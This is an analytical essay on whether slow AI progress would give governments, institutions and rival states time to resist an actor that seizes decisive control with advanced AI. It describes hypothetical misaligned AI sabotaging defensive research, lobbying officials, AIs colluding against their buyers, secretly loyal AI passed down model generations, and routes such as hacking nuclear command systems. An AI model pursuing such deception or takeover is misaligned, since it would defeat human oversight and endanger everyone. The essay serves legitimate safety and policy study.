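Building time slows a leader only if it has something to build. The main routes to control differ greatly in this respect.

| Route | New equipment the leader needs | Defence that would have to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest with robots and drones | Factories, power plants and the machines themselves | Armed forces and the industry to supply them |
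| Biological attack | Far less than an army needs | Clean air, rapid detection, stronger immunity |
| Seizing weapons that already exist | Almost none | Secure control systems and manual overrides |
| Disabling rival AI projects by hacking | Almost none | Secure data centres |
| Persuading, bribing or blackmailing officials | None | Institutions that check what they hear |

Davidson's argument is strong for conquest but hardly applies to the last three routes, where a six-month advantage in hacking or persuasion could be enough, as Kokotajlo fears. Slow construction harms the defenders in those cases, because a leader that needs only software could act within weeks, before anyone could install a manual override in each power station.

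Software attacks alone might not give a late leader decisive control. Otto and SammyDMartin describe a "blitz", in which an AI no better than people at long-term planning attacks computer networks and infrastructure soon after its creation. It would probably aim for chaos and extortion at first, then pay or blackmail people into building robots to secure its position. This second stage would take time and be hard to hide, so defenders who survived the first could still fight back. A leader with a narrower aim, such as stopping rival AI projects, might not need the second stage.

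An AI can also combine these routes. In *AI 2027*, the AI first wins the trust of its company and the US government, then builds up its forces with their approval. The buildup still takes time, but the people who could resist during that time see no reason to do so.

Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that a defence can fail completely if the attacker wins in any one field that is enough for takeover. For example, clean air would not help a country if the leader had seized its missiles. But it could remove one of the few ways to threaten everybody at once without an army.

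### Building before the leader does

Suppose a country installs good air filters and germicidal lamps in 8% of its buildings each year. A six-year gradual phase would cover almost half of them, and the next six months would add only 4 percentage points. Even if AI made installation five times as fast once the late acceleration began, those six months would add only 20 points. Most of the protection against an early attack would therefore come from the gradual phase.

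Building early also reduces the risk of sabotage. Kokotajlo worries that a misaligned AI in charge of defensive research could make a show of funding many projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. People would argue about whether the neglect was deliberate, and too few would agree to act. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences independently, then checking whether the AI had left out any good ones, but doubted that a company would go to that much trouble. An air filter that a technician fitted years earlier avoids the problem, because the later AI had no part in its design. A networked sensor is less safe, since a later AI might hack it.

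A leader that plans to conquer by force still has to build its factories when the defenders' equipment is already running. The defenders keep this advantage only as long as people replace worn-out lamps and clogged filters.

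## Would governments and companies become harder to deceive, capture or bypass?

Masks and sensors would do little to stop a leader that wins over the people who run the country. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation, usually one already taken over by its own AIs, gaining control of the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. Christiano had agreed that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company could use a state's power without matching it.

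A leader could mislead officials about what its AI can do, persuade them to cooperate, make their offices depend on its services, or take control of the AI systems that carry out their orders. It could also act before they notice.

To resist all of this, officials would need advice from AI that the leader doesn't control. Governments would need legal power to inspect and stop AI projects, and staff who know how to do both. No single person should be able to command a government's AI systems. Officials would also have to practise for an emergency, so they know who may order a data centre to shut down, who carries out the order, and what to do if the company refuses.

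### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that most policy on advanced AI tries to control which systems exist or who can use them. They also recommend *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from AI that has already spread. People can avoid a harmful use by making it difficult or costly, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage afterwards.

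One of their examples is a campaign that uses AI-generated media to manipulate an election. Avoidance includes making election interference a crime and having social networks check that their users are human. As a defence, governments can warn the public, and publishers can attach records of origin to genuine recordings. The remedies are open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election.

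Stopping a late leader would depend mostly on defence, because avoidance and remedy would both be weaker. The threat of prosecution does not deter someone who expects to control the courts, and a new election requires officials and judges whom the leader has not captured.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. They would rather pay for security testing across society, in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They note that free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than unaided people can, and that defenders gained the most from these tools because they had better access to their own systems.

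They are writing about misuse, and they assume that the public gets AI nearly as good as the best within a few months. That assumption would fail if a late leader kept its model private. They are also wary of letting governments decide which models companies may release, because such powers restrict people who have done no harm and tend to grow. This makes institutional hardening difficult, because many small defences can't switch off the leader's data centres, while a government with the power to do so could use it against the leader's rivals if the leader had captured that government.

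Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider the US federal government poor at both.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that is slower to reach advanced AI could still gain more from it in the long run if it suffers fewer costly AI accidents. This gives governments and firms a selfish reason to try harder to prevent them. But the leader's rivals would lose the chance to catch up if it took control soon after reaching advanced AI. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five said that it had a mature system for governing AI agents.

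### Could AI talk officials into giving up control?

In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted in 2025, Buterin argues that nobody should have to face a superhumanly persuasive AI alone. Each person could have a slightly weaker AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and analyses what others tell them. He mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans messages on the user's phone.

Buterin accepts that giving everyone such a tool within a few years would be very difficult. But if everything important happens within one election cycle, he thinks it may be enough to protect the people who directly make the decisions. They include politicians, civil servants, and programmers at certain companies, many of whom already consult several AIs.

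Ordinary AI already persuades better than the best people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

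AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on people's opinions did not predict the effect on their actions, so an office that checked only whether its staff had changed their minds could miss AI's influence on what they did.

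Getting a stranger to sign a petition is much easier than getting a minister to hand over an army. Ministers also hear from opponents and have a lot to lose. But a late leader would have a more capable AI and perhaps months to influence them.

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had trained against it did as well as it did. A ministry could therefore limit the length of submissions, wait before deciding, and always hear a reply from the other side. This would remove the advantage of volume, but it might not help against an AI that also chose much better arguments.

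Researchers have begun to test other defences. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label identifying it as an AI, and others also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a short warning that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate.

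Two other teams built tools that monitor a conversation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one that highlights manipulative passages and explains the chatbot's possible goal. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a separate AI to alert people when a chatbot flattered them, promoted a brand or otherwise tried to steer them.

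| Defence | Tested by | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying "AI-generated" | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
| Short general or specific warning | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4-point shift | 48% smaller |
| Live explanation of manipulative tactics | Smith and colleagues | 15.3-point shift | 3.3-point shift |
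| Live alerts from a separate AI | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 71.7% followed the steered advice | 53.7% followed it |

The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing them the chatbot's instructions worked much better, but a late leader would not publish its real instructions. The general warning is more promising because it needs no help from the leader. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between it and a warning that also revealed which side the AI would take.

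People cannot rely on noticing manipulation themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3% of shoppers who talked to a persuasive chatbot reported any bias. In the small Watchdog experiment (150 participants), 80% flagged no manipulative messages, but its alerts still made people less likely to follow the advice.

A defence that only halves a leader's chance of persuading each official can still protect a decision that needs several of them. If a leader needs a majority of nine officials and has a 60% chance of persuading each, it succeeds about 73% of the time. Halving that chance to 30% cuts its success rate to about 10%, whereas a president deciding alone would still give way 30% of the time. These figures assume that the officials judge independently. If all nine rely on the same AI adviser, whoever controls that adviser may win them all over at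 once.

Kokotajlo's doubt that a trustworthy rival would exist applies here too, because without one, officials would have nowhere else to get a good adviser. Even if the Chinese project's AI were capable enough, American leaders would not trust it. None of the experiments tested a defence against a persuader far more capable than public models, so they don't show how large a capability gap Buterin's adviser could handle.

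### Do people build defences before they need them?

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would prepare in time. As an example, he said there was no AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, in which they lose touch with reality after conversations with a chatbot. He added in Kokotajlo's 2025 discussion that even Covid had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

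Nobody in the discussion answered the example directly. Davidson came closest. He argued that employees of the leading company would pay for defensive technology because they don't want to die. Kokotajlo replied that the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power either. If outside experts listed the ten best reforms to its governance, he said, quite possibly OpenAI would have adopted none of them. He thought too few people would protest, because they could not tell a dangerous company from one that was behaving reasonably, if not quite as they would like.

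Lukas Finnveden thought that pressure from a few charities would achieve little, but that pressure from most of civil society and the US government would have a substantial effect. Finnveden expected a company's employees to have that kind of influence over their AIs if they all agreed on what they wanted.

Research on false beliefs partly answers Yudkowsky. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when nobody had told the AI to persuade. The effect was much weaker when the AI could not use evidence and counterarguments. Orchinik and Rand cite a similar result from 2024, before Yudkowsky gave his example. But believing a conspiracy theory is different from having a psychosis, and a successful experiment does not mean that people in trouble have access to such an AI.

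The record on manipulation fits Yudkowsky's view better. Researchers had already shown that chatbots with hidden aims could push people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Yet when Smith and colleagues published their tool in October 2026, they still found relatively little work on protecting people during a conversation. Difficulty does not explain the delay, since a paragraph of warning text cut the influence of political chatbots by about half.

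Societies often build defences after the damage has begun. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of road deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, before better software and faster patching made such attacks somewhat harder. In both cases people were still able to respond after the early harm. They might not be after a late leader takes decisive action, so the gradual phase helps most where it warns them through smaller versions of the same attack. Chatbots that manipulate shoppers and voters provide that kind of warning, but there might be none before a coup by military robots.

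### Which laws would bind a leader during a sudden acceleration?

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

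Through these laws, a government could learn that something is wrong. Whistleblower protection may be especially useful because it doesn't depend on the company's own account. But an acceleration that goes smoothly may produce no incident to report. If capability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold between two yearly audits. New York's fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer that has to publish a framework, so it would hardly deter a leader close to taking control of a state.

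The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Three major proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not constrain a leader that keeps its best model private.

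The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a sudden acceleration would require. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for five doublings at the pace METR measured in November.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI companies themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

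Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limits on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable by other means, so a company could stay within the limit while its AI kept accelerating.

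An agreement like this addresses the right problem, and it might hold back companies that would all prefer to slow down. It would not stop a leader that wanted control, because nobody outside the companies would enforce it. Outsiders might not know if a company broke it. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's acceleration.

So none of the new rules in force by early December would reliably stop a leader in the middle of a sudden acceleration. The US president might still use emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Using such powers would be much faster than passing a new law, but it would depend on the president alone, and the leader might already have persuaded the president or might be the president.

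### What happens when a coup no longer needs people?

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. They warn that if AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, a very small group could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy.

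Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. The plot has about a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 90 of those people, that chance rises to about 82%.

The danger is greatest if AI systems in government or the armed forces obey one person. A head of state might insist on this as commander-in-chief, especially in a crisis, and the designers might not specify what the systems should do when an order conflicts with the law. A government that adopted such systems during the gradual phase would have removed the people who might have refused such an order. The danger could arise even if only part of the army were automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

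An AI might also obey someone in secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass on that loyalty to the next, and the armed forces could eventually buy one of these systems. Military inspectors might find nothing, particularly if the company's AI was far better than theirs. Forethought thinks that building in secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult today, because it takes a lot of technical work, but much easier once AI does the research.

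A leader with exclusive access to the best AI might need neither kind of loyalty. It could hack military robots that others had deployed, or secretly build its own. It could also use the AI's advice to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and gradually weaken the courts.

Forethought proposes detailed safeguards to make institutions harder to subvert. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and independent auditors would look for hidden aims in the models and their training data. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators and oversight bodies would get AI as good at strategy and analysis as the executive's.

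A powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. Some would be harder to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would have reason to defend rules that protect them. Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they saw a clear chance. Even imperfect safeguards could prevent such a chance from arising, if they are in place before AI can help much with a coup.

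Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would hold up even if the leading company's AI turned out to be misaligned. But in the world of *AI 2027* he expects it not to, because the precautions would slow it in the race with China and US leaders would already trust the AI. The AI would also be superhuman at politics and would lobby for the choice that suited it.

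Buying AI from several suppliers doesn't protect the buyer if the suppliers' AIs work together. Davidson suggests that one of the AIs might expose the others in return for a reward. People could use courts and contracts to make such an offer believable, while an AI planning to break the law would struggle to get others to trust its promises. Finnveden supports trying such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. If the AIs became far more capable than any person, officials might be unable to tell which of them was really plotting.

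## Would rival states be able to resist the leader or act first?

A late leader that had captured its own government would still face other governments, some of which have nuclear weapons and AI industries. These rivals could resist after the late acceleration, or try to stop the leader before it got too far ahead. Their chances of success either way depend partly on how far behind they are.

### One level behind or fifteen

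Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is a threshold of AI capability beyond which whoever controls the AI can defeat everyone who has anything weaker. People who expect advanced AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage often imagine such a threshold. In the paper's example, AI passes through numbered levels of capability, and AI at level 30 might dominate a country whose AI is at level 15, but not a country at level 29. Very advanced AI could therefore easily overpower today's world without giving its owner a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind.

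A gradual phase may protect states by bringing their AI close to the leader's, but small steps help only if few of them separate the two sides. A rival six months behind is six levels down if each level takes a month, but fifteen levels down if each takes twelve days. In this example, a gap of fifteen levels is enough to lose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a sudden acceleration could create a large gap, but argue that a fast and careless one also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does little to reassure other countries, because an AI that escaped control could itself be the late leader.

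### Could a few months be worth thirty years?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead could be overwhelming. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

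Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As with Kokotajlo's 30-year lead, the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years would then shrink to two or three years. That roughly fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, but it does not support the same claim for a lead of months. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as it used to.

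Armed forces would also have to receive the new weapons that quickly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition already had its weapons and people trained to use them, whereas a leader six months ahead might have little more than designs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance. On this view, a country's strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons.

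Aschenbrenner separately argues that months might be enough because the leader's AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The leader could then shut down rival armed forces by hacking, threaten opposing politicians with small swarms of drones, or develop new biological weapons, all before re-equipping an army. The Gulf War is weak evidence about these methods, because the coalition won with weapons it had in large numbers.

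The Gulf War is also a better example of winning battles than of taking control. The coalition aimed to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

### How close were the rivals in late 2026?

China is the closest rival to the United States. Since 2023, its best models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In the first part of 2026, Epoch AI found that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models on average. So even a country with no AI developers of its own could use fairly recent AI, if it had the chips to run it.

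The gap looks smaller when reported as a percentage, but the percentages are hard to interpret. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months and concludes that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. Yet ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure the gap then averaged 10% to 15% for a year before falling to 6% in June 2026. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Both articles call their figures record lows, although Abiri's was lower. These percentages evidently come from different tests, and none shows how much more the better model could do in a conflict.

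Estimates of how soon a rival could catch up are particularly uncertain for cyberattack. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers how soon China will match American models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Most assessments suggest that China either already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year. A leader planning an attack would not know whether its rival had already caught up, and the rival's defenders might have almost a year less to prepare than they hoped.

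In November 2026, the gap seemed likely to grow. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies were closing off methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises the details. Chinese companies had used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres abroad, and trained models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called *distillation*. The smuggling crackdown began about a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI started policing distillation much more aggressively in September. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that host advanced chips for Chinese users.

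Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model largely on chips outside China. It usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek, another leading developer, was already short of chips. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who don't pay.

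Parekh reports that researchers at DeepSeek put the American lead at about three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. At the pace METR measured in November, a nine-month lead would let the leader's AI complete tasks 5.7 times as long as its rivals' AI could. The argument from hardening depends on AI spreading to rival states, but in late 2026 governments and companies were restricting that spread.

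### A small gap in models, a large gap in chips

Computing power is much less evenly distributed than good models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power its buildings could use, then combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

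Each country has many data centres, so comparing two sites does not show the balance between the countries. But the gap in chip production is even larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling parts would not close much of this gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory for its chips as it could get within China in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. However, Nvidia sells its chips to many companies, so no single leader would have all of them.

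Chinese developers can already run models on Chinese hardware. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training models on Chinese hardware is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

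A developer with few chips can stay close to the leader because following takes less computing power than leading. It can read published research, avoid experiments that others have shown to fail, and distil rivals' better models. This has allowed Chinese companies to stay within months of the frontier with much less computing power than the leaders.

The savings matter less once AI does the research, because the number of researchers then depends on the number of chips. Suppose two projects have the same model, but one has 14 times as many chips. It can run 14 times as many AI researchers, with 14 times as much total computing power for their experiments. If speed rises only with the square root of these resources, because researchers duplicate one another's work, the larger project still advances about 3.7 times as fast. In six months it does what would take the smaller one 22 months. This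 example leaves out copying, which would help the smaller project, but there would be little to copy if the leader kept its findings secret.

So a seven-month lag in released models is weak evidence of how long a rival could keep up during a late acceleration. A state might have nearly the best AI at the end of the gradual phase, then fall far behind because it can't run enough of it.

### What a disarming nuclear strike would require

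A state can make conquest extremely dangerous without matching the leader's AI if it has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways a leader might remove this capability.

| Method | What the leader would need | Could rivals see it coming? | What rivals could do |
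|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all the weapons at once | The position of every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment | Yes, if it required sensors across the oceans; perhaps not, if AI only analysed existing data better | Use decoys, hide launchers under nets, jam sensors |
| Disable command and communications | Access to the networks that carry launch orders | Probably not | Keep simple backups and give some orders in advance |
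| Intercept the missiles | An enormous missile defence system | Yes | Build more missiles and decoys |

Submarines are the hardest target because they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals that people miss. The other side could respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

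AI makes missile launchers on trucks easier to find because it is good at searching large collections of images. But many countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI. A country can build dummy launchers, cover roads with netting, or drive its launchers faster so that the attacker has to search a larger area.

A partly successful strike would still be a disaster for the attacker. If it destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would survive, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200. Aschenbrenner is much more confident that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He argues that mouse-sized drones could find and sabotage the weapons, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel as evidence that missile defence can work, since Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles. But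 at that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through.

The leader also couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real target. It could test a sensor on its own submarines or an interceptor on its own missiles, but trying out malware on an enemy's command system might reveal the malware. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and stake the country's survival on that claim. A misaligned AI that already controlled the weapons would not have to convince a president, but it would still risk losing the power stations and chip factories it needed.

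Cyberattack is the most plausible route because it avoids many of these obstacles. Some leaders have bunkers 700 metres underground, too deep for any strike to reach, but their orders must still travel through networks to the people who launch the missiles. Breaking into those networks requires no visible military build-up. CSIS mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems in hours. Nuclear command systems may be better protected than these, but a late leader's AI would be far more capable than Mythos.

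Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation, since a submarine crew can act on orders it already has. British prime ministers leave handwritten instructions on each missile submarine in case an attack destroys the government. These arrangements work however good the attacker's AI is. They can also make accidental war more likely, especially if frightened governments let more people launch weapons without checking with the capital.

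Whether these protections come in time depends on whether states can adapt as fast as AI progresses. Winter-Levy warns that dangerous periods could open up if they can't. The leader's own armed forces would also need time to test a new capability and learn to use it, however quickly its AI improved. A longer gradual phase would help the defenders most, because they could build decoys and backup communications before they knew which attack to expect.

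Nuclear weapons deter conquest better than they deter smaller attacks. A state can believably threaten to use them when its survival is at stake, but less believably when a leader disables a few of its data centres. A leader that only wanted to stop rival AI projects might therefore do so without nuclear retaliation, and the rivals would then have no way to catch up. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't help much against a leader that persuaded or bribed the officials who control them.

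### Could rivals sabotage the leader's project?

Rivals might act before the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let another build AI that could dominate it. They argue that rivals would sabotage any such project, and that because every state would expect this, none would attempt one. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

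They describe a series of increasingly serious steps. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, or hack the computers so that chips kept failing. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer might not notice the sabotage. If sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centre, then fire missiles at the data centre itself. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

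Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could do little to prevent this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

MAIM is an attractive safeguard against a late leader because it could work even if no rival has AI as good as the leader's. But a rival must notice the danger and act in time. If capability doubles every month and a rival government takes three months to detect the acceleration, debate it and respond, the leader's AI will be eight times as capable by the time the rival attacks, and copies of it might already be running elsewhere.

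The rival would also have to know which data centres to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. Without inspections, the two would be difficult to tell apart, because the companies that do the most advanced research also serve many ordinary customers.

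Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise further objections. Better algorithms and chips will gradually reduce the need for huge data centres, so sabotage could delay dangerous AI but probably not prevent it for good. Deterrence also works only if the leader believes the threat, and AI keeps changing, so the two sides may disagree about what counts as going too far. A government might wrongly conclude that an enemy was training a dangerous AI at a site, bomb the site, and start a nuclear war. The rivalry could also lead states to build more aggressive AI, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference this would make.

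### When hardening protects the leader

Much of what protects hospitals and power grids would also protect the leader's data centres. The company could use its AI to repair its own software and to watch for suspicious employees. It might do this better than anyone else, since it has the best AI and plenty of money.

This would remove the milder forms of sabotage first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if rivals could no longer use hackers or insiders, they would have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. A rival that could have quietly ruined a training run might then have to risk war to get the same result. Even today, states struggle to severely damage a chosen target by cyberattack.

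Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because each feared that a well-defended enemy would be more willing to strike first. They want similar agreements not to fortify data centres. But they also want companies to protect their AI from terrorists, and that added security may make the companies harder for states to sabotage too.

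A rival may also decide to attack early if it sees the leader's security improving. Fortifying a data centre takes years, and during that time the rival would know its chances of success were falling.

### Catching up by theft

A rival that can't build the leader's AI might steal its *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies generally reached only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. They concluded that no company was likely to get far ahead while states could steal its models. Aschenbrenner agreed that theft could let China catch up with the United States, and feared that North Korea might steal superintelligence too.

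Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents broke into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, entering through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reaching salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The incident shows that outsiders could get into a leading company quickly, but not that they could have taken its most valuable property. A state's intelligence service would have far more resources than a startup and could recruit the company's employees.

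Stealing a model helps a rival state less during a late acceleration than before one, because the stolen model quickly falls behind the leader's newest one. The rival could use the stolen model for its own AI research, but with far fewer chips it would probably advance more slowly. To stay close, it would have to steal repeatedly from a company whose security was improving. It would also have to check each stolen model for hidden loyalty to its developer.

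### Warning, and the temptation to attack first

A gradual phase gives states years to see what AI can do, build data centres, train specialists and protect their nuclear forces before the late acceleration. Winter-Levy expects states to have more time to respond when the leader has to build things that satellites can see, such as missile defences. A breakthrough in intelligence analysis, however, could happen without anyone outside noticing.

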